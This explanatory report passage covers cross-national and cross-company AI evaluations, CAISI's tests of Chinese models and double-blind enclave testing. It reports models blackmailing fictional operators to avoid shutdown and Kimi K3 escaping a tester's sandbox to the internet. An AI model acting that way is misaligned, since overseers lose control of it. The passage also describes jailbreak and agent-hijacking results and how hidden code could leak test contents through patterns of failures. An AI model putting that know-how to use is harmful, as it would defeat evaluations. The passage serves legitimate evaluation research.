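The Singaporean and Korean institutes have since tried running the same test separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes twelve office tasks, six from each institute. In one, an agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that previous meeting mention that the agent's employer is thinking of suing the other company, and the agent has to keep this from the outsiders.

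The institutes agreed on the tasks, the three models, the judge model and the marking criteria. Each then built its own software to run the test and ran each model ten times on each task. The table shows how often a model did everything correctly without mishandling any data.

| Tasks written by | Model | Run by Singapore | Run by South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
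| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within 5 points of each other, which is encouraging. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, with 35 successes in 60 runs in one system and 21 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time if all the runs were independent. They aren't quite independent, because each task appears ten times, but the gap is hard to dismiss.

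Model B's results differed between the two systems almost entirely because it completed the work correctly much less often in Korea's. It handled the data safely in 60 of 60 runs in Singapore's system and 59 of 60 in Korea's. It is hard to tell what caused the gap because the systems differed in several ways at once. In Singapore's, a second language model played the user and talked to the agent directly, while in Korea's the agent had to use a tool to contact the user. The institutes also set different limits on the length of a run. Singapore excluded 17 overlong runs on the Korean tasks from its scores, which slightly raised its figures for those tasks.

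Automated marking worked much better than in Vancouver. The institutes replaced general questions about safety with 5 to 15 narrow ones for each task, such as whether any email contained an API key (a kind of password for software). When people checked a sample of runs, they agreed with the automated judge on 99.3% of the criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for Korea's. The remaining disputes were mostly about what a criterion meant. For example, one agent was supposed to summarise a set of reports without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge marked it as safe, while the human marker said that the test had not taken place.

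### Secrecy, and China's absence

Secret questions played little part in this work. In Paris, the network used public collections and published its translations on GitHub. Most of the Vancouver tasks also came from public tests, so a developer could have trained on them. The Singaporean and Korean tasks were new, but the institutes accessed all three models over the internet and have since published outlines of all twelve tasks and the full marking criteria for two. The private part of the 2024 British cyber test was closer to a held-out suite.

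The members see a need for secrecy in some areas. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can about their methods but withhold test material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The network could be open about its exercises partly because it avoided the most dangerous subjects.

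China is not a member of the network and has not taken part in any of its exercises, although Mandarin was one of the test languages in both Paris and Vancouver. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues still counted only three published exercises. The UK–US test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 is separate from these, as is Singapore's double-blind test, in which neither side sees the other's secrets.

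### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Competing companies have more reason than allied institutes to be suspicious of each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and in August they published their findings on the same day. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of these models were already available to the public.

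Each company tested the other's models through the ordinary developer interface, and neither handed over weights. Both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because these would have interfered with the tests. The testers could then see how the models behaved without protections that are normally in place for customers.

Anthropic looked mainly at how the models behaved in invented situations, such as when a user asked for help with a crime or the model learned that its operators planned to replace it. It found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including simulated attempts to plan terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their fictional operators to avoid being shut down.

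OpenAI tested whether Claude kept to its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, whether it resisted jailbreaking, how often it made up facts and whether it schemed. The Claude models did well on instructions but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to draw out invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Whether declining more or answering more scores better depends on the marking scheme, and a company that wrote the scheme alone could favour its own model.

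Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, since each knew its own models far better than the other's. They described the exchange as a pilot and do not seem to have published a second round. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking terms that forbid customers to use the model to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Even after both sides agree to such a test, it depends on the tested company's willingness to give access.

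### From partners to rivals

The exercises have produced some agreement on method. In July 2026 the network published its first joint guidance, the NAAIMES document on automated tests. Under the guidance, testers who compare models should always mark them in the same way, but may prompt them differently to find out what each can do at its best. They should also check a judge model against human markers and keep full records of every run, including the settings and exact model version. The exercises had run into trouble on roughly these points. The guidance leaves out most of the problems specific to testing agents, which the members plan to take up next.

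Much of this would carry over to a treaty. If Singapore and South Korea can agree on narrow yes-or-no criteria, American and Chinese experts probably could too, at least for subjects neither side considers secret.

The exercises cannot show how a tester or a developer behaves when the result matters. In Paris and Vancouver the institutes said that they were more interested in methods than in scores, and they did not reveal which result belonged to which model. No developer risked losing a licence or a release date. Google and Mistral had published the weights of the Paris models before the exercise began, so they could not submit a weakened version and had little reason to. OpenAI and Anthropic risked some embarrassment, but each was testing the other at the same time, and both wanted to look responsible.

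Rival states would argue over choices that the partners treated as research questions. A state that wanted its model to score low on a test of cyberattack skills would ask for a single attempt at each task, a short time limit and a high temperature, and could defend each as normal practice. The other state would ask for ten attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeded.

Faulty tasks would be another problem, and they are harder to find in a secret suite. When a low score is a pass, a fault like the misnamed file helps the tested state, which would have no reason to complain.

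The Singapore–Korea result suggests what might happen if two rivals each insisted on running the test on their own systems. If an agreement required a model to succeed in at least half of its runs, Model B would have passed on Singapore's system, with 58%, and failed on Korea's, with 35%. Singapore and South Korea could treat the gap as a software problem, but two rival states would each have grounds to suspect the other of tampering with the test, and they could not settle the matter from the scores alone.

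## US government tests of Chinese models

The closest existing case of one rival testing another's models with secret questions involves no agreement. Since September 2025 CAISI, the American institute, has used both public and secret tests on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It doesn't need the companies' permission, because they publish their models' weights. A company whose models do badly may lose customers abroad, but CAISI has no power to stop it from releasing them in China.

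### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

The first evaluation came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 tests. Some of the tests were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, and in software engineering and cybersecurity it solved over 20% more tasks.

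The differences in security were larger. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As an agent, it was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow planted instructions that led it away from the user's task.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as a national victory. He said, "The report is clear that American AI dominates," and called the DeepSeek models "adversary AI". Chinese readers therefore had good reason to doubt that CAISI was neutral, whatever the quality of its testing.

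CAISI published its second evaluation, of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025. Most of the capability tests were well-known public ones. Kimi scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems (93.1% to 91.8%) but far lower on Cybench, the hard cybersecurity test that the allied institutes also used (40.0% to 73.5%). CAISI also tested the model on Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi agreed with about 26% of them when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

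### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the rating scale

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. DeepSeek had reported scores level with those of American models about two months old. CAISI found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine tests in five subjects, and describes two of them as held-out and uncontaminated. PortBench, which CAISI wrote, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. Hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. ARC-AGI-2 is a test of abstract reasoning from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used its "semi-private" set, which the foundation doesn't publish but a few outside parties may have seen.

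To combine the nine scores, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use when students have answered questions of unequal difficulty. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model's odds of success on a task, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which here cover 35 models and 16 tests.

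CAISI sets its ability scale so that every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4's. (In later reports, CAISI says that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so 200 points slightly more than triple them and the ratio is about 14.) Both ratings have a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could plausibly be from 11 to 18.

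This sounds like a bigger difference than the test scores suggest. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and V4 solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total score of 50%. At 14 times the odds, GPT-5.5 would solve 99% of the easy tasks, a gain of only 9 points, and 61% of the hard ones, for a total of 80%.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling rating, which depends on which subjects the tester includes and how it weights them. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test it listed for V4, so that one set of puzzles probably had about as much influence on V4's rating as all three mathematics tests.

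### Did V4 have help from public questions?

V4 scored close to GPT-5.5 on some well-known public tests but far below it on the two held-out tests. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, though CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of training on test questions. The table gives CAISI's scores on six of the nine tests. The last column shows the ratio of GPT-5.5's odds of success to V4's, calculated from the total scores.

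| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Private | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% | 4.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 1.3 |
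| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 2.7 |

The gaps on the private tests are too large to be due to chance. On PortBench, the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 is 34 points, and a later CAISI report gives standard errors of 2.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.4 for V4.

Some of the gaps on the public tests are small because the tests have become too easy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores of 96% and 90% leave little room for a larger gap. The odds ratio of 2.7 shows the difference more clearly than the 6 points do. The three mathematics tests, which the table omits, are nearly useless for this comparison, since V4 scored 96–97% on them and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. But this doesn't explain the small gap on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later scored 90% on that test, so GPT-5.5 had room to pull further ahead of V4.

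The CTF-Archive-Diamond result is the hardest to reconcile with contamination. The benchmark's 285 "capture the flag" challenges, the same kind of task as in Cybench, come from a public platform developed at Arizona State University. If V4 owed its good public scores to questions it had already seen, it should have done relatively well here too, but GPT-5.5's lead was largest on this benchmark. However, CAISI ran V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the full score from those. A solution with many steps may also be harder to memorize than the answer to a multiple-choice question.

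GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scores within 3 points of V4 on the five tests in the table for which both have a result. If contamination had inflated V4's public scores, V4 should do better than mini on public tests and worse on private ones. V4 leads mini by 3–7 points on the three public mathematics tests, where both score at least 90%, but it also leads by 3 points on PortBench. The scores could still be this close if OpenAI had contaminated mini to the same degree, but the simpler explanation is that models of roughly this ability do well on the older public tests and badly on PortBench.

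A model's ranking also depends on what a test measures. In July, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified by 87% to 81% but lost to it on PortBench by 61% to 78%. SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair an existing project, while PortBench tests whether it can write a whole program in another language. A model can be better at one than the other, so these results alone don't show that Anthropic cheated.

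V4 is therefore probably weaker than GPT-5.5 at long, difficult tasks, regardless of who holds the test questions. Contamination may have added some points to V4's scores, particularly on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found signs of contamination in models from three American companies. CAISI could have looked for contamination by rewording public questions and checking whether V4's scores fell, but it did not report doing so.

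DeepSeek chose which tests to report, and that could explain why its own figures were more flattering than CAISI's, even without contamination. Developers like to publish the tests on which they do well, and CAISI found V4 roughly level with the best American models on the tests DeepSeek selected. A state allowed to choose its own tests under an agreement could get flattering results in the same way, without any leaked or memorized questions.

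### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. NIST still released CAISI's next evaluation, of Z.ai's Chinese model GLM-5.2, on 17 July. The evaluation was dated 8 July.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the spring.

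CAISI also used private tests of security and safeguards. For one, it wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. With only 30 requests, a model that refuses 90% in the long run could easily score 80% or 100%. GLM-5.2 refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a web browser without stating a purpose.

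The next test was a joint one. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported their results on 23 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on two main tests:

- ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can.
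- The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it would have failed under an agreement that allowed no successful attacks.

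The institutes did not name the American models in these comparisons, which makes them harder to check. An older model, GLM-5.2, also scored differently in the two reports. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report, with a standard error of 0.9, and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. The difference is small, but it could decide a result near a pass mark, and it arose on a public test of a model with published weights.

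CAISI released an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano and colleagues also tested the model for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Because the weights are public, anyone, including Z.ai, can run the same model to check these results.

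### Reasons to believe the results, and to doubt them

CAISI took several precautions that a treaty inspector might copy. It chose its tests for V4 before it saw the results, so it could not drop tests on which V4 did well. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommended. To check that it was running the model properly, it repeated a test that DeepSeek had run, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. For GLM-5.2, it repeated two such tests and used Z.ai's prompt for mathematics; the scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

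These checks work best for short questions. GPQA-Diamond scores can show that a model is badly installed, but they are little help in checking the software that lets a model act as an agent on PortBench or CTF-Archive. CAISI used the same simple agent software for every model and limited how much text each could process. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such choices. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that its model does better with different software, and settling this for PortBench would be hard without showing DeepSeek the tasks.

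CAISI has also published results that favour the Chinese models. By May 2026 it had found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, though in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to agent hijacking than other open-weight models.

UK AISI's separate tests provide some outside support. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks, as CAISI had also found, and matched the slightly older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. That put it 4–7 months behind the best closed models. The two institutes aren't fully independent of each other, since they work together and CAISI runs its tests on UK AISI's software, but the British government has less to gain from an American lead.

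Outsiders still can't check PortBench. In May CAISI promised a detailed description of it, which would let experts judge the design but not the individual tasks or the marking. But outsiders can repeat the public tests, and the large gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond means the evidence of V4's weakness doesn't come only from secret questions. A custodian that used some public tests alongside its secret ones would give a suspicious state at least some results it could verify.

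The independence of CAISI's leadership is another problem. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that one head of CAISI had been removed after four days in April and another had resigned in July after three months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, the removed head's former employer. Khanna also objected that CAISI no longer published its findings on censorship in Chinese models. If CAISI may be told to withhold some results, its reports can mislead readers even if every published score is accurate.

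More of the testing is now likely to be secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the American cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the director of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing. Classifying the process may protect the test questions better, but China would have even less reason to trust tests run by an American intelligence agency than those run by a standards office.

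American politicians have used both low and high scores against Chinese models. Lutnick took low scores in 2025 as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a joint report that cited CAISI's finding on GLM-5.3 as evidence that Chinese models had become dangerously capable. Both arguments may be sound, since a model can be worse than its rivals and still be useful to criminals. But they show that a tester could be biased in either direction. An American tester might want a Chinese model to score low in a commercial comparison, but would have a reason to want a high score under an agreement that limited dangerous capabilities, because a high score would mean the model had failed the test.

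Chinese publications describe the gap differently. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure can be consistent with a lag of several months, because V4 was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests but far behind on PortBench. How large the gap appears depends heavily on whether it is given in percentages or months, and on whether the tests are easy or hard.

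Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), which appeared in September, contains a Chinese translation of a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The introduction to the translation called the report a product of confrontational thinking and warned that it did not represent objective facts. This criticism was of CNAS, not CAISI, but CNAS wants the Commerce Department to do more testing of the kind CAISI does and to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. That would be much faster than CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which is dated 22 days after the model's release, or the Kimi K3 assessment, which took a week and included only a few tests.

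*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues for testing as part of a middle course between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. A government that uses test results to decide what its citizens may buy has a stake in those results, however careful its staff are.

### What Chinese evaluators can test

To test GLM-5.2 and V4, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It sent nothing to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services, so neither company could have seen a PortBench task.

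CAISI tested the American models by sending the tasks to commercial services over the internet, so OpenAI and Anthropic, or their cloud partners, have had more opportunity to see PortBench than any Chinese developer. A Chinese critic could fairly argue that PortBench is only nominally held out from OpenAI. There is no sign that an American company has exploited this, but DeepSeek would have to trust that none has.

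A Chinese institute could test GPT-5.5 only over the internet, if it could get access at all, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. It could safely use each question only once, and it would get a different version of the model from the one CAISI tested. For its tests of ability, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with some outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A Chinese tester would face those safeguards and could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. CAISI has agreements with five American developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and can test models before their release.

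Chinese evaluators have nevertheless tested American models. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report on its tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and self-replication. For each area, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry.

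Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that helped to write the framework behind those thresholds, launched a monitoring platform in November 2025. It scores Chinese, American and European models on public tests of cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Public tests are a natural choice for Concordia because it can send the questions to American servers without revealing anything secret. But its results are more exposed to contamination than CAISI's results on PortBench.

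The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has run a regular safety test since April 2024 and has applied its tests to Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT works with an industry alliance to get developers to take part. This is closer to CAISI's relationship with American companies.

The asymmetry comes from how companies release their models, so it could change. A Chinese institute could secretly test gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that CAISI used in its first two evaluations. CAISI briefly faced the opposite situation with Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet available. The two institutes ran only a selective set of tests, citing the model's "hosting setup". They did not say whether they withheld private questions to keep them off outside servers, but any careful institute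 would have done so.

Running downloaded weights isn't completely safe either. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from another tester's closed environment and reached the open internet, according to Khanna. An agent that can do this could also leak the test questions.

Testers can use open weights only after the developer releases them. By the time CAISI published its findings on V4 and GLM-5.2, anyone could already have copied the models, and a failing result could not have undone the release. An agreement that required testing before release would have to cover Chinese weights while they were still as secret as OpenAI's. Testers may also lose access to weights after release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, CAISI would have to send its questions to servers in China or give up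 testing those models.

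## Double-blind evaluation in secure enclaves

CAISI could hide its questions from DeepSeek and Z.ai because both companies had published their weights. When the weights are secret too, either the evaluator normally has to send its questions to the developer or the developer has to hand over its model. Double-blind evaluation is meant to avoid this. Both sides send their secrets in encrypted form to a computer that neither can look into, and the computer returns only the result they agreed on. Nuclear inspectors have built instruments called information barriers on the same principle. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that outside tests of closed models have to protect both sides' secrets, and that existing methods especially neglect the evaluator's.

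### Keys and encrypted memory

The protection comes from a secure enclave in the computer's processor. Chip makers sell enclaves to customers who rent computers from a cloud company and worry that the company might read their data, or run a different program and return false results.

The maker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The maker publishes certificates confirming that the public keys belong to its chips. A valid signature therefore shows that a message came from a genuine chip, as long as nobody else has learned the secret numbers.

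Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The key stays in the chip, which destroys it when the enclave stops, so a cloud company administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so GPUs need the same protection. According to Scher and Thiergart, Nvidia's version worked on only one GPU at a time in 2024, which is too few for the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts the links between several GPUs. The protection seems to slow models only slightly. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at under 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article.

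### Checking what runs inside

Encrypted memory alone wouldn't protect the evaluator, because a program inside the enclave can read everything there and might send the questions to the developer. Each side therefore needs to know exactly what software is running before sending its data.

The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test. Each layer computes a hash of the next before starting it. The chip puts all the hashes into a report and signs it to produce the attestation.

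A hash is only a long number, so the two sides also need a way to tell which software it stands for. Trask and colleagues use reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code in the prescribed way gets the same file, with the same hash. An American institute and a Chinese one could each compile the code and compare its hash with the one in the attestation, without having to trust each other. If someone has substituted different software, a single honest outsider can expose it by publishing the mismatch.

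Each side also checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, and that the report contains a random number that side has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also includes a fresh public key from the enclave, which each side uses to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. Attestation also describes the machine at a single moment. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights or test environment, the hashes would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. But the procedure they describe measures each layer as it loads, so catching a later change would require another mechanism.

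Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in instructions, because their source code is secret. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable because every user of the chip gets the same version, so a cloud company can't use that code to target one customer. Their argument is good for concerns about a cloud company, but weaker for concerns about a government that could press the maker to leave a flaw in every chip.

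### Running a test

An enclave protects one customer from the cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation has two customers, who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate the solution with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave running a short public program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both check the attestation, send their numbers and read the answer.

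Suppose a British institute has 400 secret requests for help with cyberattacks and wants to know how many of them an unreleased model refuses. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for sharing sensitive data, has a free program called PySyft for arranging this. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other privileges.
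2. Both sides ask for an attestation and check it.
3. If they need to fit their code together, each uploads a mock version of its secret, such as invented questions or a dummy model, for the other to practise on.
4. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The institute uploads its questions and marking code.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves or rejects it. The enclave runs nothing that both have not approved.
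6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

A host state could abuse the right to switch off the enclave, even though it can't see how the test is going. It could fake a power failure whenever the other side was about to test a model that the host was worried about.

Step 5 is also awkward, because each side may have secrets in its code. The code that runs a model reveals the model's design, and marking code can reveal what the questions are about. Trask and colleagues therefore let either side black out passages. Even a secret program consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. Free software libraries for building models contain many functions that only calculate and some that can open a network connection. The two sides agree on a list of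 permitted functions that only calculate, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages use nothing else. The institute can't read those passages, but it knows they contain no command to send its questions out of the enclave.

The list limits where the hidden code can send data, but the code can still influence the result. If the developer receives a mark for each of the 400 questions, its hidden code could make the model fail in a pattern that spells out a message. Those marks can hold 400 bits, or about 50 characters of text, which is enough to describe what the test was about. Reporting only a total between 0 and 400 would limit the message to less than 9 bits.

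### The 2024 trial

OpenMined first tried this across two organisations, UK AISI and Anthropic, in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that none of the material was secret. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for one of its own. UK AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The test ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first GPU with an enclave.

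Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives the running time only as under two hours. The test used just five rows of data, so these times are little guide to how long a real test would take. The trial was meant to find out whether a government and a company could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, and they could. But Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code, and the researcher running the test could see the model's whole architecture.

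CAISI has since taken up the idea. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released on 27 March, announced a joint research agreement on testing models when the data, the model or the test has to stay confidential for reasons including intellectual property and national security. The two organisations will use PySyft, and NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards. The announcement does not name a model or a test. PortBench would be an obvious candidate, since American developers' servers can currently read its tasks.

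### Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a closed model in this way with questions that were really secret. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models and no longer new by then. It ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud.

Some of the questions came from AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The pilot drew on a reserve of prompts that no model had ever processed, so no developer's server could have recorded them. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

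The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, ran this test. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January (Fortune, 2026). AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and marked the replies. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test, using its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

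The secret reserve prompts protect well against contamination but not against teaching to the test. Trask and colleagues say that outside suppliers wrote them under confidentiality agreements and that members of AILuminate's working groups generally did not see them. But the working groups wrote the hazard categories and the criteria for a violation, and Google DeepMind belongs to the working group behind AILuminate, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Google, like anyone else, could also train on the 12,000 practice prompts.

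Trask and colleagues report no scores for either test. They don't say how many prompts the testers used, how long the runs took or what they cost, and they describe no attempt to break into the enclave. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* refers readers to separate posts by AVERI and MLCommons for details. As in 2024, Trask and colleagues found that computing was not the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took more effort.

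The pilot covered only questions and written replies. A cyberattack test like The Last Ones would need its whole simulated network inside the enclave. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves could also let an evaluator fine-tune the model or look inside it. But they think it would be complicated to specify which code the two sides had approved and what the evaluator was allowed to learn.

### Google's several roles

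Trask and colleagues say that cheating is still possible with enclaves, but the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude. That is reassuring when both are outsiders with no stake in the test. The table shows who did what in the 2024 trial and in AVERI's test.

| Role | 2024 trial | 2026 test with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the model | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Supplied the questions | UK AISI | MLCommons |
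| Ran the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Made the processor | AMD | Intel |
| Made the GPU | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Verified the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

In 2026, the company that was not supposed to see the test questions owned the computers that stored them. Its services also signed and verified the attestation meant to reassure AVERI.

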